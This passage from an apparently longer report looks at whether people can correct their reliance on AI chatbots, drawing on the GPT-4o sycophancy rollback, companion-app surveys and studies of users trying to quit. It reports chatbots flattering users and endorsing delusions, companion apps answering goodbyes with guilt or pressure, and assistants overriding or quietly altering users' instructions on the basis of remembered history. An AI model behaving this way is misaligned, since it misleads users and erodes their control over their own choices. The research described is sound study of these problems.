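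Both results could be accurate, because the survey asked about AI in general and the records covered only ChatGPT. People might have returned to ChatGPT but stayed away from other assistants. A simpler explanation is that people who had just spent two weeks without AI thought of themselves as lighter users. The 2018 Facebook study had a similar gap. The records could also have missed a modest effect, because only about half of the original participants shared them.

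In the direct test of correction, the best available measure shows no clear lasting fall in ChatGPT use. This doesn't mean that people failed to correct a mistake, because the researchers chose participants for how much they used ChatGPT, not for wanting to use it less. Many also had good reasons to go back to a tool that helped with their work.

The 14-day group was still less lonely at the follow-up, by 0.16 standard deviations, which is harder to explain if its use of ChatGPT had largely returned to what it would have been otherwise. The estimate could be too high by chance, or the people who answered the last survey could have differed between the groups in ways the adjustments missed. Some people may also have gone back to ChatGPT for work while still asking friends for things like recipes. They would then have corrected for the part of AI use that was keeping them from other people,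 though their total minutes or messages might hardly have changed.

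## How people use, resist and leave AI companions outside experiments

In the trials of companion AI, researchers paid people to follow a set schedule. Outside the trials, a company can change a chatbot overnight, and users can complain, put up with the change or leave. The best-documented example involves GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

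OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

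In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for a fifth of the total, training favors the frank reply by 0.74 to 0.66. Doubling their weight to two-fifths makes it favor the flattering reply by 0.72 to 0.68.

Some expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was "slightly off," but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the update. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight and released it. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

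Optimists can point out that complaints got a worse product withdrawn within days, without a law or a lawsuit, while skeptics can reply that users' approval had helped create the flattery and then get it released. Both can be right, because a user can press thumbs-up after one pleasant reply and still be put off after reading fifty. The April flattery was also unusually blatant, and a milder version might have drawn few complaints. OpenAI fixed the model for everyone at once, so users didn't have to change their own habits.

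### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Four months later, in August 2025, users complained for the opposite reason when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing style (The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026)). They were defending the version that OpenAI had restored in April after withdrawing the update.

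OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company had used their feedback to adjust the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had responded to market pressure, but by moving its newer models toward the qualities that made GPT-4o hard to give up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested again, partly because they found the new model cold. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

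By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates its popularity among people who had a choice, because only paying subscribers could choose between models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, to take an invented figure, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. It could also be a large number of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000.

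The protests show that some users will fight to keep a model that others criticized as sycophantic, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable can expect to lose goodwill among some of its paying customers. The protests don't show that the protesters were failing to control themselves, because someone who wanted GPT-4o for writing stories, or simply liked it, may have had nothing to correct.

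Removing a model doesn't necessarily end the attachment, since users can form a similar one to its replacement. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. Participants kept their own companions during the study, so it doesn't show that the new chatbot could replace them, but it suggests that a user who leaves one companion might start seeing another in much the same way after only a few conversations.

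### How many people have an AI companion

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, published in November 2026, a third said they had an AI companion and 93% said they had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Even if all of the other 7% had an AI companion, nearly four in five young people with a companion would also have a strong in-person friendship. So a lack of friends doesn't explain why most of them use one, though they may still see their friends less than they otherwise would.

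An earlier survey of American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media produced much higher figures. More than seven in ten had used an AI companion at least once and more than half used one regularly, according to The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025). "Regularly" can mean just a few times a month, according to *Living with AI Companions*. About half of the teenagers saw the chatbots as tools rather than friends. The two surveys covered different countries, and their wording may also explain part of the gap, because having a companion suggests a stronger bond than having used one.

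Among American adults, trying a companion app is much more common than using one often. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% had tried one: 10% had used one once, 17% several times, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some of the less frequent users had probably lost interest, but others may have only just started, and a one-time survey doesn't show how many were in each group.

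Survey questions about companion apps also leave out people who confide in general-purpose chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a model such as ChatGPT or Claude for social, emotional or personal purposes. The center then surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026. Asked how they would feel about losing these personal conversations, 24% expected to miss them a lot, 40% a little and 36% not at all, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*.

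Multiplying 24% by 27% suggests that about 6% of American adults online would miss these conversations a lot. This figure doesn't measure how many people have a problem, since people also miss things that are good for them. In the same survey, 11% of the users said they would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family, and 59% preferred friends or family.

### Who was still using Character.AI a year later

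About a quarter (108) of the Character.AI users who answered both surveys in *Living with AI Companions* had stopped after roughly a year. The paper describes them both as having given up Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots, so it isn't clear whether some had switched to a rival chatbot.

The people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to still be using it a year later. Each step up in intensity, apparently of one standard deviation, nearly doubled the odds. For example, if a typical user had a 75% chance of continuing, a user one step above would have about an 85% chance. Neither coming to the app mainly for companionship nor telling it personal things made a clear difference. The people most affected by the app may be the ones who keep using it, as with slot machines.

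Companionship became more important among those who stayed. The researchers asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords and used a language model to sort the answers. Of the 331 people who continued, 173 (52%) gave answers that suggested companionship in the first survey, and 217 (66%) did so in the second. These people don't seem to have grown bored, though anyone bored enough to quit was no longer in the group.

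Heavy users were less likely to answer the second survey and more likely to keep using Character.AI, so the true share who quit may be lower than a quarter. But everyone in the study had already used it for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year, so the study missed people who try a companion briefly and lose interest.

The paper also links sustained use to lower well-being. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being. Both links were small. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity would spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time was associated with about 0.14 of well-being. By this route, their well-being would be lower by

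0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations.

The remaining association between intensity and well-being was about 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

These results can't show that chatbots caused people to spend less time with others. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use thought to reduce it. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, a change in someone's life, such as a move to a new city, could explain both the chatbot use and the reduced time with others. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks supports the idea that chatbots can displace human contact, but most of its participants used ChatGPT for work.

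### Teenagers trying to quit

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, written between January 2023 and April 2025 by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots to cope with stress or loneliness, and others to make up stories or pass the time.

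Some of these teenagers noticed without help that the app was harming them. In 40 posts, the writer realized that it was affecting their life more than they had intended. One quit after spending a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romance. Others knew about the harm but struggled to act on it, with 60 posts expressing frustration at being unable to stop and 36 asking for advice on how to quit.

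Quitting often didn't last. In 15 posts, the writer had stopped for a while and then gone back. One teenager had deleted the app countless times but always reinstalled it when feeling low. The teenager used the app to cope with bad moods, so that was when staying away was hardest. Similarly, the viewer in the economic example returned after a bad day even though the habit had weakened.

In 18 posts, the writer used chatbots less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busy with other things, often without deciding to quit. One teenager who had found a boyfriend saw no reason to keep role-playing with a chatbot when they had "the real thing." Such a change could last because staying away no longer takes willpower. But it depends on finding company, which a lonely teenager can't just choose to do, and the chatbot may become attractive again if the relationship ends.

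In almost as many posts, 17, the writers said they had left because Character.AI had become too censored. The company had added filters that blocked some content, and users found the conversations duller or more irritating. These teenagers used the app less because it had become worse for their purposes, so a rival with fewer filters might attract them. In six posts, the writer had already tried similar sites.

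All of these posts came before Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. They are therefore better evidence of what teenagers do unaided than later posts would be, though the filters were also the company's decision.

### What people say helped them quit

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for effective ways to overcome chatbot addiction. They analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people said they were addicted to chatbots. They classified 125 as coming from people mainly absorbed in role-playing stories, 86 from people attached to a chatbot as if it were a person, and 13 from people who compulsively asked it questions. The rest didn't clearly fit any of these types.

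Only 79 posts and comments rated a way of quitting, and the most common methods had very different results:

| What people tried | Said it helped | Said it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or cutting down, for example by deleting the app | 13 | 15 |
| Hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories or gaming (role-players) | 18 | 1 |
| Spending time with real people (those attached to a chatbot) | 4 | 0 |
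| Spending time with real people (role-players) | 0 | 3 |

The results suggest that people do better if they replace what the chatbot gave them than if they only stop using it. One person advised choosing hobbies that match the characters, so someone whose characters were chefs might take up cooking. Someone who used a chatbot for company may need other people's company rather than a hobby. But some replacements, such as gaming, can be engagement-optimized too.

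Too few people tried each method to show how well any of them works. Of the seven who tried spending time with others, the four attached to a chatbot had good outcomes and the other three had bad ones. If four good and three bad outcomes were assigned to these seven people at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35. But the researchers compared several methods and types of user, so one comparison could easily look striking by chance. People who had taken up a hobby may also have been more determined, or less attached, than those who only deleted the app.

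### Whose stories reach a forum

People who quit a chatbot easily have little reason to write about it. Suppose 1,000 people try to quit, and 700 find it easy while 300 struggle. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second post about it on a forum, the forum will have 14 posts from people who found it easy and 60 from people who struggled. A reader would conclude that about four in five people struggle, when the actual share is 30%.

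The way researchers select posts and comments makes this worse. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for words such as "addict," "obsess" and "unhealthy," so they were bound to find distress. Their search found 6,133 posts from a forum with more than 2.5 million members, and it could only capture members who wrote about the subject. Shen and colleagues used the highest-ranked comments on Reddit, where users' votes raise a comment's rank, so popular advice may be overrepresented whether or not it works.

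In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied two forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. They classified 153 posts, about 13% of those in their breakdown, as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. They point out that these communities encourage people to share their experiences and reassure each other, which affects the problems people write about and how they describe them. People who see their chatbot use as a harmless hobby also have little reason to join.

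But forums can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A person who doesn't realize that a chatbot is harming them won't ask for help, and someone who no longer talks to anyone else may not write to strangers. The posts are good evidence that some people notice a problem, try to quit, fail and sometimes succeed later, but they can't show what share of users do any of these things.

### When the chatbot won't say goodbye

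Some companion apps make it harder to leave even a single conversation. In 2025, researchers had a language model pose as a user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and recorded the replies that tried to keep the user there through guilt, curiosity or pressure:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
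| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37% for the first five apps. Adding Flourish, which is designed for mental health and well-being, lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies said the chatbot would suffer if the user left, or described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm.

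The researchers then tried these replies on 1,161 people who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed mostly because they were curious about what the chatbot would say, not because they were enjoying themselves. Some people who got pushier replies stayed to object. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

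An extra minute or so is a small loss, and many users never encounter the tactic, since only about a quarter of users on three real apps say goodbye before they leave. But it works when someone has already decided to stop, and a person with a self-control problem finds that decision the hardest to carry out. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI has used a similar appeal when people try to delete their accounts, warning them that they will lose "the love that we shared," along with their chats and characters.

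People do resist the more obvious tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The average rating was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 when the chatbot begged the user not to leave and 74 when it described grabbing them. The offer to say one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest, averaged 43, which was not clearly different from the neutral reply.

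Companies could learn from this to stop using messages that beg users to stay and keep using ones that make them curious. The same researchers say that companion apps eventually lose many of their users, although sessions can last as long as those on gaming platforms. A company that is losing users has a reason to avoid tactics that drive them away, but also to hold the remaining ones for longer.

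## Arguments that AI would escape correction, and arguments that it would not

In August 2024, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argued that AI could become more addictive than novels, television or TikTok because it doesn't depend on what other people produce. TikTok can only choose among existing videos, while a chatbot can keep writing new replies to what a user has just said for as long as they stay. Pataranutaporn and Mahari warn that people who get used to this may lose some of their capacity for relationships in which the other person also wants things, a condition they call "digital attachment disorder."

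People can tire of a chatbot even when it gives them unlimited personal attention. In the month-long British trial, participants found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging as the weeks passed. But the researchers fixed each chatbot's warmth in advance, so the trial can't show what would happen if a company adjusted it to each user. Some participants also came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so not everyone will stop wanting it when the novelty fades.

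### Asking the product about itself

The most distinctive reason to think that AI could escape correction is that a chatbot, unlike a cigarette, can answer questions about its own use. Someone who suspects that they rely on a chatbot too much may ask it whether they do, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to give the answer they hope for. Flattery may weaken the judgment a person needs to detect it. In Myra Cheng's experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they had been right in a quarrel.

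The flattery can also be hard to spot. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that their actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like analysis and contains no outright statement that the user was right.

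However, Cheng's experiments measured how people judged one quarrel, not their judgment in general. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot were not clearly less willing than others to admit they might be wrong. Someone can misjudge a quarrel and still notice a few months later that the chatbot always takes their side. Flattery therefore probably delays detection more often than it prevents it.

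Personalization could make warnings less useful, because two people may get different flattery from the same product. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving a model a stored profile of its user often made it agree with that user more, though this did not happen with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A friend who tries the same chatbot without that profile may see nothing wrong with it.

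But a warning doesn't have to describe each user's chatbot in detail. The banner telling people that a chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong applied to everyone, yet it left them about as sure that they had been right. Poor fit seems to be less of a problem than the small effect that even a well-fitting warning has during the conversation.

Warnings might work better before a habit forms, and AI has drawn attention earlier than tobacco did. Pataranutaporn and Mahari were struck in 2024 by how little interest lawmakers took in AI companionship, yet New York's rules took effect only 15 months later. Early attention could persuade some people never to start. But much of it so far has focused on suicides and severe delusions, and a person who asks a chatbot about their marriage twice a week may not see any connection to their own use.

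### Slow costs and absent friends

*How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that the harm in the worst cases builds up over months, as several features of a product act on one person in particular circumstances. No single exchange causes it, and the user could reread any one conversation and find little to object to.

Cigarettes also harmed people slowly, and many people quit. But other people could see and smell a smoker's habit, and educated women in the 1960s seem to have influenced each other to smoke less. Friends can't react to a private conversation with an AI if they don't know about it.

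They may also hear less about the problems behind it. *In defense of social friction* (2026), Anat Perry's commentary on Cheng's experiments, defends the disagreements that flattering advice lets people avoid. Hearing a friend say "I'd have been angry too, if I were her" is unpleasant but may save a relationship. Perry doubts that companies will supply such answers on their own, because personal development does "not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics," according to Neuroscience News' *How AI "Sycophancy" Warps Human Judgment*.

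*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from individuals to whole social networks. People influence friends of friends whom they never meet. If AI companions replace some friendships, less of the influence on each person will come from other people, and social norms may change more slowly. The paper presents these causal links as hypotheses for others to test. If they hold, a norm against relying on AI for comfort would presumably spread more slowly too.

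The evidence on whether people consult their friends less is mixed. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that 22% of people who asked its chatbot Claude for guidance mentioned seeking other support. Many others may have talked to a friend without saying so, and the figure doesn't show whom any of them would have asked without Claude.

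Friends also flatter, and they often hear only one side of a quarrel. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people wanted reassurance mainly from those close to them. A chatbot could provide some of the pushback that friends don't, for instance by playing the other person while the user rehearses an apology. Knox and colleagues list this kind of practice among the possible benefits of AI companions. Strangers, like the Reddit readers in Cheng's study, may be a better source of pushback than friends or today's chatbots.

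### Leaving alone

People can leave a private chatbot without leaving their friends. This is the clearest advantage AI users have over the students in the TikTok experiment, who were in a collective trap. When ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they met more people in person.

AI users also have plenty of alternatives. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a much smaller survey of 170 active users, found that they used an average of 2.83 chat services each, and 17.6% used just one.

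Having several assistants makes it easier to drop one, but someone who moves from one flattering assistant to another has not corrected for the flattery. People may also hesitate to leave an assistant that has stored information about them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that leaving means teaching a new system one's preferences from scratch, and that the loss becomes psychological when the history includes intimate disclosures.

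Companies have made the practical side of switching easier because they want each other's customers. Google's *Make the switch* (March 2026) announced tools for importing memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini. Claude has an import feature too, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. But an imported profile may also give the new assistant information about what its user likes to hear.

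Portability can make it easier to leave an account, but it can also prolong a user's attachment to a companion. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes one user who copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters.

Human relationships often end because someone moves away, marries or loses interest. Knox and colleagues worry that AI companions have no such natural endpoints, and they cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" theirs. Guilt can keep a user with a chatbot even if none of their friends use it. Designers could build in an ending, as they did for some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left. But a company that earns money for each month a user stays has little reason to do this.

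Chatbots are also harder to give up because, unlike cigarettes, they are useful for work. A person who deletes ChatGPT to stop seeking sympathy from it late at night also loses a tool they may use all day. In Zou's survey, 20% of people who used Microsoft's Copilot had a plan from their employer or school, and some of them may have little choice about keeping it.

Users can give up only the personal use of AI, as some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues did when they restricted it to practical tasks. A rule such as "no questions about my relationships" is simpler than most diets, but the assistant is still open on the screen, and one message is enough to break the rule. People may also lose less than they expect by giving up AI completely. Time spent working did not clearly change in the two-week experiment, though in most jobs it is easier to work slowly for two weeks than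 for a year.

### What companies earn money from

Companies that train models on immediate ratings will tend to get models that people like at first. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases the conversations undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated them positively. A company that collects ratings only at that point would reinforce the behavior it should remove.

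Subscriptions could give companies a better incentive than advertising does. A service that sells advertisements can earn more from each extra minute people spend on it. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for three hours, and a lighter user costs less to serve, so the company mainly needs subscribers to be satisfied enough to renew.

However, only 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan in Zou's survey. Renewal is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. Another user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* kept paying because "losing access felt unbearable," and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because paying customers asked for it. Companies that sell subscriptions make money from whatever makes people unwilling to cancel, which can be attachment as well as good advice.

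Pataranutaporn and Mahari propose a tax on engagement with AI, to encourage short, regular use. Like a tax on phone time, it would also fall on useful hours.

Competition could also make matters worse if customers choose whichever model flatters them best. Conlon and Schwardmann provide some evidence against this. Extra sycophancy made people 1.5 percentage points less likely to want a chatbot again, though this result is weak. People were also 5.6 points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 than GPT-4o. They seem to have cared more about other qualities than about extra flattery.

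But all 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Just over half of the people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a sycophantic chatbot to two franker ones. Competition may therefore keep flattery near its present level.

Georgetown Law concludes that companies are unlikely to reduce sycophancy on their own where doing so conflicts with how they make money. Anthropic is at least a partial exception. It found that Claude flattered people more often when they objected to its first answer, so it trained newer models on invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older ones had given in. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic used its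 own model as the judge, and other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement. The company did not report whether people liked the franker model as much, which will affect whether competitors follow.

### An assistant that keeps people to their plans

Knox and colleagues criticize products for serving only what a user wants right now, which is like handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. An AI assistant could instead help users stick to what they decided earlier. For example, a user might ask it on Sunday to refuse all role-play after 11 p.m. that week and to remind them why. Unlike an ordinary time limit, it could also distinguish an hour spent messaging a sister from an hour spent watching videos.

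An assistant that overrules its user can cause new problems. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) found that assistants with a long record of a user sometimes used it to justify contesting a new instruction. Some resisted openly, which left more tasks unfinished. Others finished the task but changed what the user had asked for, which is worse if the user doesn't notice. The paper concludes that the user's current choice should take priority over remembered history.

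A commitment device needs an exception to that principle, because its purpose is to let an earlier choice override a later one. The exception is easier to defend when the user set the rule explicitly than when the assistant inferred it from old conversations. Even then, users can avoid a strict assistant by switching to a rival, just as they can leave a flattering one.

### Wrong answers and bad advice

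Many of these arguments depend on what people ask about, because bad advice is easier to notice on some subjects than on others. A user whose chatbot approves a faulty formula may see an absurd total in the spreadsheet the same afternoon. But if the chatbot approves of an angry message to the user's brother, the brother may only call less often, and the user may not be able to tell whether the message was the reason.

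*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that the way people check answers can encourage flattery. Suppose a user believes that a diet takes off 2 kilograms, while the evidence a chatbot finds points to 6. A very reliable chatbot would give the evidence most of the weight and answer 5.6. A less reliable one should give its evidence less weight and answer 4. A company that wants the weaker chatbot to pass for the better one has a reason to make it exaggerate and answer 5, because answers further from the user's belief make a chatbot look more reliable.

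This changes if the user accepts answers close to their own belief of 2 and looks up the ones that surprise them. The user then checks bold answers more often, and checking tends to expose a weaker chatbot. The company may do better if the chatbot says 3, which is closer to the user's belief than the chatbot's best estimate is. So a user who checks only the answers they dislike gives the company a reason to flatter them. In the model, the company loses that reason if the user checks agreeable answers just as often, although the chatbot would still exaggerate.

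People often can't look up who is right in a personal dispute. If they check none of the answers, the theory predicts exaggeration rather than flattery, so it can't explain why chatbots take the user's side in these disputes. Training on users' approval is a more likely cause of this behavior.

Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, and found that Claude's sycophancy varied by topic. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09). People objected to Claude's answers more often when the topic was relationships than when it was something else. Claude was sycophantic in 18%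 of the conversations where people objected, compared with 9% of the rest.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference, or between moral and other decisions, in how a chatbot's advice affected people's choices. This is a reason not to distinguish too sharply between types of decision, although none of their tasks involved a personal quarrel.

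Practical errors don't always teach people to distrust a chatbot either. The programming students blamed their own questions. Still, they could see that their program had failed, and with more attempts they could have compared chatbots by results. A person who takes bad advice about a marriage can't go back and try different advice in the same argument.

Using chatbots at work could also affect how people treat their personal advice. Someone who has caught a chatbot agreeing with a false figure may be more careful when it agrees with them about their sister. But if it has been right about spreadsheets for a year, they may also trust what it says about her.
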